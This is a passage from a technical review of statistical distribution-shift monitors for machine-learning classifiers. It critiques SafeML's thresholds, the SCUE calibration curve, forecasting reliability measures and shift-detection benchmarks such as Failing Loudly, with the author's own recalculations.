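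Correlation makes a monitor less sensitive and also causes false alarms. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, show that the KS and CvM tests are not distribution-free when the data are dependent. Their critical values then depend on how values at different times are related, so the usual table does not apply. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), which applies a KS test to text from language models, uses the simpler formula above and concludes that correlation reduces only the test's power, not its control of false alarms, which is not true in general. The mistake matters little for the language models because their median lag-one correlation was only 0.061, but it would be serious for video frames. If 120 frames behave like seven independent ones, the average KS distance on unchanged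 data is about 0.3 instead of 0.08 (own rough calculation).

The ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem because it draws frames one by one, which destroys the correlation between neighbours. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive frames, which preserves the correlation within each run. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) uses this method to compare a time series with a theoretical distribution. In simulations with 100 to 800 values, the accuracy of its p-values depended on the length of the series and the strength of the correlation. A window of 120 frames contains only six blocks of 20, too few for much confidence in the result. Climate researchers face the same problem, which Lanzante examines for the KS and Kuiper tests in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*.

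Engineers can set the threshold from recorded drives instead of formulas. They record many separate drives on which the classifier performs well, cut them into windows of 120 consecutive frames, and compute each window's distance from the reference set. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% on similar drives, however correlated the frames are. But this threshold may be so high that the monitor detects very little. Sampling one frame per second for two minutes also gives a window of 120 frames, which are much less correlated but take longer to collect (own reasoning).

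### A traffic sign that the network had never seen

For their second experiment, Farhad and colleagues trained a network on images of German traffic signs. It classified 99.73% of the images correctly, which left too few errors to test the monitor. They removed one kind of sign from the training data but kept it in the test data. The network had no label for this sign, so it misclassified every image of it, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. Roughly nine in ten errors then came from the missing sign (own calculation).

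The experiment measured distances between features from the network's last layer, not between raw pixels. With a suitable threshold, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. The experiment is a better test of shift than the CARLA comparison of right and wrong predictions, because the missing sign was outside the training data, as a sign might be when a car crosses a border.

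But as in the 2021 study, the researchers used the labels to group the errors together, which a monitor on the road cannot do.

The comparison also lacks a control group of a single familiar sign. The incorrect group consists mostly of one kind of sign, while the correct group contains all the others. As described, the reference set is a uniform sample of the training data, so it contains many kinds of sign, and any group with only one kind would lie far from it. For example, the 60 km/h sign makes up about 4% of the benchmark's images. If one of the network's features is high only for this sign, a window of correctly classified 60 km/h signs has a KS distance of about 0.96 for that feature (own calculations). The researchers would have to test such a window to find out whether the monitor detects unfamiliar signs or merely a lack of variety. Sorting the window by predicted class, as the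 original SafeML procedure does, would largely remove this problem.

### Thresholds in SafeML today

Later papers claim more for the 2022 method than its experiments support. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes the method as automatic tuning that optimises performance, but itself uses a fixed p-value limit of 0.01 for single images, without a power analysis or a threshold from misclassified data. The paper leaves adjusting SafeML's sensitivity during operation to future work.

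SafeML's current documentation gives no formula for window size or threshold. It still leaves both to experts on each application, who choose the threshold after training the classifier and before deployment. Under the SafeML guidance, the window must be long enough to represent the incoming data, and engineers should check their choice against the data rate, the distribution and the delay they can accept. According to the project's front page, SafeML is experimental research software, not a safety certification, and users should validate the system's response to an alarm as well as the window and threshold.

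Following the project's advice to measure false alarms and missed shifts takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no alarm in 60 independent windows without a shift, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 5% (own calculation). Sixty consecutive windows from one drive are not independent, so the engineers would need closer to 60 drives. They would also need labelled windows with accuracies just below the required level, which the CARLA experiment lacked. They could start by adding such windows to Fraunhofer IESE's *SafeML Thresholds*, a public repository for reproducing the 2022 study.

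## From an alarm to an estimated error rate

The 2022 experiment in CARLA had no windows with an accuracy between 0 and 0.8, and its monitor only checked whether a distance exceeded a fixed threshold. In 2023, Farhad and colleagues built windows with every accuracy from 0 to 1 and used them to convert a distance into an expected error rate. They call the result the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE), where "scope" means the conditions the system was designed for. An error rate is easier to act on than a distance because engineers could, for example, set a stricter limit for a pedestrian detector near a school than elsewhere. The first SafeML study had also estimated accuracy from distances, but it didn't calibrate the conversion on shifted data.

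### Building the calibration curve

1. Engineers take labelled images that they did not use for training and corrupt some of them, for example with artificial fog. If corruption makes no sense for the data, they can train the model without one class, so that inputs from this class are unfamiliar.
2. They run the classifier on these images and separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.
3. They draw batches with a rising share of wrong predictions. In batches of 50, an error rate of 0.3 means 35 right and 15 wrong.
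4. They measure the distance D between each batch and the training data.
5. They fit a second-degree polynomial to the results: error rate ≈ a · D² + b · D + c.
6. In operation, the monitor computes D for the current window and reads the expected error rate off the curve.

Farhad and colleagues also tried higher-degree polynomials, but the fit improved too little to justify the extra complexity. The method requires the estimated error to rise with distance. A parabola has a turning point, so engineers have to check that this point lies outside the calibrated range (own reasoning).

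SCUE sets the error rate to 0 when the distance is below the smallest in the calibration data, and to 1 when it is above the largest. (The paper's formula has the inequality for the smallest distance reversed.) An error rate of 0 is overconfident, because even if a classifier gets all 50 images in a window right, its true error rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence (own calculation).

### Fog, frost, snow and blur on traffic signs

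Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE on the German traffic signs with a 12-layer network that classified 99.6% of clean validation images correctly. They calculated distances from the 100 outputs of the network's last layer instead of from pixels. Principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a few combinations that keep most of the variation, reduced these outputs to 11 numbers per image. The distance for a window is the average of the distances for these 11 numbers.

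For calibration, they corrupted a random half of the test images. They added fog to 75% of this half and frost to 75%, so half of the corrupted images had both. The network's accuracy fell to about 64%. They then slid a 50-image window over a separate set with three pairs of corruptions: the same fog and frost, frost with snow, and two kinds of blur that the calibration had not included.

The monitor raised an alarm when the estimated error rate exceeded 0.5, a limit the researchers chose arbitrarily. A false alarm is an alarm on a window whose true error rate is below 0.5, and a missed window is one whose true error rate is above 0.5 but which raised no alarm. Each cell gives the number of false alarms out of all alarms, followed by the number of missed windows.

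| Distance | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CvM | 3 of 9 false, 2 missed | 6 of 12 false, 2 missed | 7 of 15 false, 0 missed |
| AD | 4 of 10 false, 2 missed | 10 of 16 false, 2 missed | 7 of 15 false, 0 missed |
| KS | 0 of 11 false, 1 missed | 7 of 14 false, 3 missed | 5 of 13 false, 0 missed |
| Wasserstein | 7 of 14 false, 2 missed | 13 of 20 false, 1 missed | 8 of 16 false, 0 missed |
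| DTS | 9 of 17 false, 1 missed | 14 of 19 false, 3 missed | 17 of 23 false, 1 missed |
| Epps–Singleton | 4 of 11 false, 1 missed | 6 of 10 false, 4 missed | 9 of 16 false, 0 missed |

Across all six distances, 38% of the alarms were false for fog and frost, 62% for frost and snow, and 54% for blur (own calculations). The curve therefore became less reliable when the corruptions changed. With blur, most of the mistakes were false alarms, which are safer than missed failures, and the monitor missed almost no failing windows.

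These figures are based on only about eight failing windows per column, and the best result in the table, zero false alarms for KS on fog and frost, may be a counting error. The number of failing windows should be the same for every distance and should equal alarms minus false alarms plus missed windows. For fog and frost, this sum is 8 or 9 for five of the distances but 12 for KS (own calculation).

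The researchers also tried an alarm limit of 0.4 for fog and frost, which gives far more cases. With KS, the monitor raised 139 alarms, 16 of them false, and missed 15 windows. This is good evidence that the distance rises with the share of misclassified images in a window, at least for corruptions included in the calibration.

However, the failing windows seem to differ from the rest only by chance. If the network is right on 64% of the images, a random window of 50 has an error rate above 0.5 about 1.5% of the time, and above 0.4 about 23% of the time. Among 590 windows, about 9 would then have an error rate above 0.5 and about 135 above 0.4, which is close to the 8 or 9 and the 132 to 142 that most of the results imply (own calculations; there were at least 517 windows). A car driving into fog is different, because the fog affects every image in the window.

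Farhad and colleagues conclude that SCUE performs much better than the hard thresholds of 2022. With the old KS threshold, the monitor raised 89 alarms, 72 of them false, and missed 97 windows. With a fine-tuned threshold, it raised no alarms. But if the curve rises throughout, an estimated error above 0.4 means a distance above some fixed value, so a hard threshold at that value would raise the same alarms (own reasoning). The comparison therefore shows that the old thresholds were badly placed, but not that a curve detects failures better than a threshold.

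### Choosing the window size by bootstrap

The 2022 power analysis compared means and relied on assumptions about the distribution of the data. Farhad and colleagues replaced it with a bootstrap version that uses the monitor's own distance:

1. Draw n correctly classified inputs and n misclassified ones at random.
2. Measure the distance of each group from the reference set.
3. Count the trial as a success if the first distance is below the test's critical value and the second is above it.
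4. Repeat many times. The share of successes is the power for windows of size n.

On the simulated driving data, this gave 140 samples, compared with 120 from the earlier method. The 120 included a safety margin. Without it, the earlier figure was 91, so the new one is about 54% higher than the one it should match (own calculation). The earlier method also looked for a difference between the training and test data, whereas the new one looked for a difference between right and wrong predictions. The researchers nevertheless regard the closeness of 140 to 120 as validation.

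For the traffic signs, the KS, Anderson–Darling and Epps–Singleton tests all gave the same sample size, and the researchers chose 50. A sample of 50 is enough to distinguish a window of only wrong predictions from a window of only right ones. If half of the predictions are wrong, the gap is half as large, and a test needs about four times as many images, or 200, for the same power (own calculation).

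The researchers also apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of bootstrap trials, so more trials require a larger window. At their 10% significance level, increasing the trials from one to 1,000 more than triples the sample size required for KS (own calculation). A deployed monitor, however, tests each window only once.

### The Epps–Singleton test

Bootstrap p-values take a lot of computing time, which is why Farhad and colleagues added the Epps–Singleton test. This test compares characteristic functions instead of ECDFs. The characteristic function of a variable X is

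φ(t) = E[e^(itX)] = E[cos(tX)] + i · E[sin(tX)]

where E means the average, i is the square root of −1, and t is a number the user chooses. Two distributions are identical if their characteristic functions agree at every t. The test checks only two values, t = 0.4 and t = 0.8, which performed best in Epps and Singleton's simulations with nine families of distributions. It therefore reduces each sample to four averages, two of cosines and two of sines.

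For the reference values 1 to 5 and the shifted window 3 to 7 from the earlier example, the average cosine at t = 0.4 falls from 0.31 to −0.35, while the average sine hardly changes, from 0.79 to 0.77 (own calculations). The test combines the four differences into one statistic, W₂, allowing for how much each varies by chance. In large samples without a shift, W₂ follows a chi-squared distribution, so a program can calculate the p-value from a standard formula without resampling.

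A polynomial did not fit the relation between W₂ and the error rate, so the researchers used a logarithm. They report a typical error of 0.33 and an R² of 0.81. These figures cannot both be right if they refer to error rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 every time would give a typical error of 0.29, and an R² of 0.81 would imply a typical error of about 0.13 (own calculations). The researchers had hoped the test would reduce the number of samples needed, but it did not, and it was not among the best performers.

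### Forecasting stock prices

A forecasting model outputs a number, so its predictions are more or less accurate instead of right or wrong. Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, proposed two measures for such models. The first, StaDRe, estimates the reliability of a forecast from a recent stretch of data X*:

StaDRe = ½ · [2 − (1/m) · Σ εᵢ² − f(c, X*) / f(c, O)]

Before deployment, a program clusters the training series by pattern. In operation, it finds the cluster c that X* fits best. The εᵢ are the model's errors on m members of that cluster, f is the Wasserstein distance, and O is a series of zeros. A high score means that the model did well on similar data and that X* is close to those data.

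Dividing by the distance to zero makes the score depend on where the cluster lies. Suppose the model made no errors on either of two clusters and X* is 0.1 away from its cluster in both cases. StaDRe is 0.94 if the cluster's values average 0.8 and 0 if they average 0.05 (own calculations), even though the forecasts could be equally good.

The second measure, StaDRo, is meant to test robustness. Engineers fit a second-degree curve of error against distance, choose the largest error they can accept, and read off the corresponding distance d. Then

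StaDRo = True if f(X, X*) / d ≤ 1, and False otherwise

where X is the training set. This is again a hard threshold, but the engineers derive it from an error limit.

Akram and colleagues tested both measures on the daily closing prices of five stocks, including Google and JP Morgan. They trained two neural networks for sequences, an LSTM and a GRU, on the first 80% of each series to predict the next day's price. In the remaining 20%, the errors grew with distance and shrank as StaDRe rose. The StaDRo results cover 24 windows of 70 days, 11 for Google and 13 for JP Morgan, and StaDRo classified all of them correctly. For Google, the limit was a root mean square error of 500, and the three windows that StaDRo marked False had errors between 620 and 1,287.

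This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted the curve on the validation period and tested StaDRo on windows from the same period. The error limits also fall in gaps that make good and bad windows easy to separate. If the limit for JP Morgan were 5 instead of 8.5, no distance threshold could separate them, because a window at distance 66.7 has an error of 7.16 and one at 78.9 has an error of 3.28 (own calculation). The researchers also left out data without a shift, so the experiment does not measure how often the method raises false alarms when nothing has changed.

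Time is another possible explanation. Google's distance from the training data grew in almost every window as its price moved further from the old range. A rule to stop trusting the model after 560 days would have given the same verdicts for Google as StaDRo (own calculation).

Tests on stock prices can show that the method works technically for regression, but they provide little evidence about safety. The actual price is known the next day, so users can measure the forecast's error directly, which is not possible in a car. A 70-day window is also far too long for detecting a hazard on the road, and a limit on price errors has no connection to physical harm.

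For quantum machine learning, the evidence is even weaker. *Q-SafeML* measures distances between a model's correct and incorrect predictions, expressed as quantum states. Its experiments used simulators instead of quantum hardware. Its best correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.54 over four datasets, which the paper reports as not statistically significant. With four points, significance would require about 0.95 (own calculation). The correlation was also positive, so larger distances went with higher accuracy.

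### Equal distances, different errors

A calibration curve gives the correct error rate only if shifts during operation harm the model in the same way as the corruptions used for calibration. The batches in SCUE mix correct and incorrect predictions, whereas weather usually changes all images a little.

Suppose heavy fog moves a feature by three standard deviations and makes the network misread every image, while light fog moves it by 0.55 standard deviations and causes no errors. The true KS distance from the training data is then 0.22 both for a window in which a quarter of the images have heavy fog and for one in which all the images have light fog. The error rate is 25% in the first window and 0% in the second (own calculations, with invented figures). A curve calibrated on heavy fog gives 25% for both, and more data from heavy fog would not correct this.

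In the JP Morgan results, two windows had similar distances, 63.1 and 66.7, but the forecasting error was almost three times as large in the second, 7.16 compared with 2.43.

Underestimating the error rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. SCUE averages the distance over 11 components, so a fault that completely changes one of them raises the average KS distance by only about 0.08 for a window of 50 (own calculation). If the network needs that component to distinguish two speed limits, it could misread one of them every time while the estimated error rate barely rises.

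*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, a later demonstration by the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, shows why detecting unfamiliar data is not enough. The institute calibrated SCUE for a traffic-sign classifier on 1,500 batches of 50 images, then applied it to photographs of house numbers. The estimates for house numbers were between 0.88 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.11 for traffic signs. These high estimates are about right, but only because no traffic-sign label is correct for a house number.

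The second example is harder to judge because the demonstration does not report the detector's actual error rate on the new data. It used a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The estimated error rate was about 0.44 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and between 0.01 and 0.15 on COCO itself. If the actual error rate on Cityscapes were 10%, the estimates would separate the two datasets equally well, but the Cityscapes estimate would be about four times too high. Engineers could test the assumption by labelling a few windows from each new condition and comparing the error rates on those windows with the curve.

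### Using the estimate in a model of the whole system

Safety engineers need to know how likely the whole vehicle is to do something dangerous, and a classifier's errors are only one part of this. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a simple bound:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(failure | in scope) · (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_out is the probability that the system is operating outside its intended scope, for example because a car trained on German signs has crossed into France. The formula uses the worst-case assumption that every out-of-scope use leads to a safety-related failure. If the probability of failure in scope is 0.1% and the car is out of scope 1% of the time, the bound is 1.1% (own calculation). Almost all of that comes from out-of-scope use, so better testing within scope would hardly lower it.

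Farhad and colleagues suggest SCUE as the scope component of an uncertainty wrapper, which Aslansefat and colleagues compared with SafeML on traffic signs. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), a wrapper's estimate is dependable if it is an upper bound on the probability of error that holds at a stated confidence level. SCUE doesn't meet this standard because its curve runs through the middle of the calibration data, so the actual error rate is above the estimate in a large share of windows. Engineers could fit a curve to the upper end of the data instead, but the guarantee would still cover only the shifts in the calibration data (own reasoning).

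*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) connected SafeML to a Bayesian network in a simulated vehicle platoon. The network combines SafeML's result with the sign the classifier recognised, the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors. It assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". Three of these states show the effect of a SafeML flag, both when the car keeps to the speed limit the classifier read and when it exceeds that limit.

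| State | Within limit, no flag | Within limit, flag | Over limit, no flag | Over limit, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 42.5% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Elevated risk | 15.1% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 17.6% |
| Critical ML failure | 4.1% | 54.1% | 4.0% | 42.5% |

Without SafeML, "fully safe" remained the most likely state in the network when the classifier misread a sign and the car was driving faster than the real limit. A SafeML flag makes "critical ML failure" the most likely state.

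However, SafeML supplies a yes or no, not an estimated error rate. A p-value of 0.011 leaves the probability of critical failure at 4%, and a p-value of 0.009 raises it to 54%. An estimate like SCUE's would allow a gradual response. If the monitor supplied a 30% probability that the classifier is unreliable, the probability of critical failure for a car within the limit would be 0.3 · 54.1% + 0.7 · 4.1% = 19%. Critical failure would become the most likely state at a probability of about 43% (own calculations). The result would depend on the calibration curve and on the probabilities that the engineers built into the network, and the simulation validates neither. SCUE also needs a window of images, while the platoon monitor checks one at a time.

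### What the German specifications cover

Two SafeML papers from 2025, both co-authored by Aslansefat, mention that DIN SPEC 92005 cites the method, but neither describes what the specification says about it. DIN, Germany's standards organisation, published the specification, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024 as guidance on measuring uncertainty in machine learning. Its contents list includes run-time monitoring, out-of-distribution detection and requirements on statistical confidence and overconfidence, but no heading names SafeML. Its traffic-sign example uses an uncertainty wrapper. Fraunhofer IESE, which helped to write the document, also names wrappers as an example of how to meet the specification's requirements. Michael Kläs, one of the inventors of the wrapper, was deputy chairman of the project.

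A citation in this DIN document would not make SafeML an approved safety method, because the document's scope excludes the uncertainty criteria that safety functions need, such as those for detecting people in a hazardous area. The exclusion also applies to assistance systems.

A newer specification, DIN SPEC 91527, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), deals directly with run-time monitoring. It lists 92 metrics, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance, but not Kuiper, Cramér–von Mises, Anderson–Darling or Epps–Singleton. Its two worked examples are about credit decisions and energy forecasts.

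## A benchmark of shift tests on altered images

Most of the SafeML experiments grouped inputs by whether the classifier had got them right, which a deployed monitor cannot do. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) avoided this in *Failing Loudly*, presented at NeurIPS in 2019. They altered test images in known ways, drew samples of different sizes, and counted how often each of several tests raised an alarm. They mainly asked whether a monitor should compare the pixels, a compressed version of them, or the classifier's outputs.

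### Reducing each image to a few numbers

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests is severe. The researchers therefore reduced each image to a few numbers before testing. They tried several ways of doing this:

- Principal component analysis gives 32 weighted sums of the pixels, which keep about 80% of the variation in the colour images they used.
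- Random projection also gives 32 weighted sums, but with random weights, so it needs no training.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image to 32 numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. The researchers also tried one with random weights that they never trained.
- The classifier gives one probability for each of its ten classes. A cruder version keeps only the predicted class.

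The benchmark also included a "domain classifier", a second classifier trained to tell reference images from window images. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two sets differ. It must be retrained for every window.

Any reduction gives the same numbers to many different images, so it can hide a shift completely. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but expect them to be rare unless an attacker designs them.

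### Maximum mean discrepancy

The researchers then compared the reduced images in one of two ways. They either ran a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction, or one joint test on all the numbers together. The joint test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar the images are to each other:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

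The first average covers all pairs of different reference images, the second all pairs of different window images, and the third all pairs with one image from each set. The function k, called the kernel, measures similarity:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two images' lists of numbers. The kernel is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. It is larger if the distributions differ, because images are then more similar to others in their own set than to those in the other set.

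MMD can detect the XOR shift from (0,0) and (1,1) to (0,1) and (1,0), which feature-by-feature tests miss. With σ = 1, the average similarity within each set is (1 + e⁻²) / 2 = 0.57. Every squared distance between the sets is 1, so the similarity between them is e⁻¹ = 0.37. MMD² is therefore about 0.40 (own calculation).

The result depends on σ, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With σ = 100, all four XOR points count as nearly identical, and MMD² falls to 0.0001 (own calculation). If σ is too small, no two photographs count as similar, and the test can't tell whether the two sets differ. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the images in the two sets combined. To improve on this, *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) ran the benchmark with a kernel learned from the data, and *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) proposes a rule for calibrating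 the kernel.

MMD needs a permutation test for its p-value, and the computation grows with the square of the sample size. Two sets of 1,000 images form about 2 million pairs, and two of 10,000 form about 200 million (own calculation). The researchers therefore ran the joint test only on samples of up to 1,000 images.

### Why a classifier's outputs can reveal a shift

The idea of monitoring a classifier's outputs comes from an earlier paper by Lipton, Wang and Smola, who called it black box shift detection. They showed that it works for label shift. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of cats and mistakes 20% of dogs for cats. If a is the share of cats, the share of images that it labels "cat" is

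0.9 · a + 0.2 · (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.7 · a

Any change in a therefore changes the predictions too. With more classes, the argument requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often each class receives each label. A classifier that answers "cat" for 70% of cats and 70% of dogs does not have an invertible matrix, so a cannot be inferred from its predictions.

The proof doesn't cover noise or rotation, but these often make a classifier less confident, so its probabilities may change. Obtaining these probabilities also takes no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates them for every image.

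Tests on a classifier's outputs cannot detect a change that the classifier ignores. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that such tests rarely detected a change in the proportion of women among X-ray patients. This can be an advantage, because a change that leaves every output the same cannot cause new errors unless the correct answers have changed.

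A test on the classifier's outputs can also miss a harmful change if the errors cancel out. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a new camera makes the classifier confidently mistake 30% of the cats for dogs and 30% of the dogs for cats. The distribution of its outputs can stay the same while its accuracy falls to 70% (own example).

### Detection rates by method and sample size

The benchmark uses two datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of shift:

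- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100
- small, medium or large combinations of rotation, displacement and zoom, with rotations of 10, 40 or 90 degrees
- adversarial changes, which are calculated to mislead a classifier
- a "knock-out", which removes some or all images of one class
- a medium image transformation combined with a knock-out
- a medium image transformation in a sample that contains only one class

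Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. With five random splits of each dataset, this gives 300 comparisons per method and sample size (own calculation). Samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and all tests used a 5% significance level. The table shows how often some of the methods raised an alarm.

| Features and test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
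| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 26% | 36% | 47% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, KS | 11% | 30% | 36% | 46% | 54% | 63% |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 18% | 31% | 38% | 47% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 3% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 21% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 55% | not run |
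| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 40% | 43% | 53% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier probabilities, MMD | 16% | 25% | 35% | 47% | 50% | not run |

KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best at nearly every sample size. They detected 70% of the shifts with 1,000 images, while tests on raw pixels needed 10,000 images to detect 72%. Part of this difference comes from the milder Bonferroni correction for ten tests instead of 784 or 3,072, which lowers the critical KS distance as much as multiplying the sample size by 1.7 to 2 would (own calculation). The rest must come from the features themselves.

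The probabilities also worked better than the predicted classes alone (47% against 22% with 100 images). A distorted picture of a cat may still get the label "cat", but with less confidence.

The researchers were surprised that many separate KS tests could match a joint test despite the correction. For the classifier's probabilities, the KS tests were clearly better. A likely reason is that a confident classifier's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. If the top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99 for every image, the KS distance for that probability is 1, the largest possible. MMD hardly changes, because the images have moved by only about 0.01 in the space where it measures distance (own reasoning).

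Every sample in these comparisons contains a shift, so a test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5% of the time would have a detection rate of 5%. The chance level is therefore 5% (own reasoning), although Rabanser and colleagues describe detection rates above 50% as better than chance. A rate of 20% is evidence that a test responds to the shift, but a monitor that misses four shifts in five is of little use.

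### What small windows missed

Detection rates differed greatly between shifts, which the averages don't show. The rates below are for the best method, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities, and each is based on 30 comparisons.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Large noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
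| Small transformation | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium transformation | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large transformation | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 13% | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Knock-out | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium transformation and knock-out | 13% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| One class only, medium transformation | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 10 or 20 images, the method never detected small or medium noise, small transformations or a knock-out. With 100 images, it detected small noise and the knock-out about as often as a test raises false alarms.

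The size of the shift largely explains the knock-out results. The probability for the removed class is close to 1 for images of that class and close to 0 for the others, so removing the whole class, a tenth of the images, produces a KS distance of about 0.10. With ten tests and a large reference set, the critical KS distance for n images is 1.73 / √n, so detecting this shift takes about 300 images. Detecting the removal of half the class takes about 1,300, and detecting the removal of a tenth of it takes about 36,000 (own calculations). The detection rate was 33% at 500 images and 70% at 10,000, as expected if the test detected only the complete knock-out at 500 images and also the half knock-out at 10,000.

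The easiest shift to detect was a sample with only one class, which the test caught every time when the sample had 20 or more images. A run of identical road signs could therefore set off such a monitor even if the classifier labels them all correctly.

The share of altered images affects detection as much as the strength of the alteration does. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 25% of the shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. When all were altered, it detected 64% with 100 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods that examine images one at a time may work better when only 10% are altered.

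### Alarms on unaltered images

The benchmark includes samples without a shift, but the paper only plots these results and gives no overall false-alarm rate. Five splits per dataset would be too few to establish one. A test that raises no alarm in five independent trials could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence (own calculation).

The tests unexpectedly detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, a split that most people treat as random. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 · 10⁻⁵. The shift was real but did not harm the classifier.

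To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that the domain classifier scores as most typical of the new data and measuring the monitored classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but it can exaggerate the harm. If 10% of the images are altered and the monitored classifier is correct on 50% of these and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 94%. The check would give about 50%, because most of the labelled images would be altered ones (own calculation, with invented figures).

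The more recent *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* measured false alarms directly, by running 60 comparisons without a shift on the same two datasets. A faster approximation of MMD, with its threshold set by a permutation test, had a false-alarm rate compatible with 5% at every sample size. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the Wasserstein distance over random projections, had a fixed threshold of 0.05 and raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons. SafeML's fixed thresholds carry the same risk of false alarms.

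### What the results mean for SafeML

The benchmark supports SafeML's change from comparing raw pixels in its 2021 traffic-sign study to comparing last-layer features in 2022 and 2023. It also suggests that the 2021 window of 15 images was far too small, since KS tests on raw pixels detected only 3% of the shifts with 10 images and 15% with 20. For the 50-image windows of 2023, the most comparable benchmark result is the 47% detection rate for tests on classifier probabilities.

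The comparison is only approximate, for three reasons. SafeML's 2021 procedure sorts the window by predicted class, so it would probably miss a knock-out, while the benchmark pools all classes. The 2023 method averages the distances over all features, while the benchmark raises an alarm if any single feature differs enough. The benchmark did not test Kuiper, Cramér–von Mises, Anderson–Darling or Wasserstein, so its results do not show which of SafeML's distances works best on classifier outputs.

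In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested some of these distances on features from just before a network's final layer. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others. On one of these, their smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images, and Cramér–von Mises already had a high detection rate at 16. But they do not report how often the tests raised an alarm on unshifted windows, so the rate could be high partly because the test raises alarms too easily.

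### Newer benchmarks

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* also repeated part of the original benchmark in 2026, covering KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Its detection rates differed from the original rates by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections, and the researchers could not fully explain one of them.

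The repetition did not include classifier outputs, so it does not test the original study's main finding. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the repetition, the KS tests detected none of the adversarial changes and MMD detected 7%, because these changes barely affect the distribution of each pixel. In the original study, tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 83% across both datasets, which implies at least two-thirds on CIFAR-10 (own calculation).

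Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) changed the question in *When to Trust a PFN* by separating harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of the first. It uses 14 datasets of tables, images and text, and monitors models that classify new data from examples supplied with each query. The researchers call a shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. They set every threshold to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data and used windows of 128 inputs. The table shows averages over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts (own calculations from the study's results).

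| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| Internal features | 90% | 63% |
| A version of MMD | 94% | 83% |
| CALD, on the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, on the model TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

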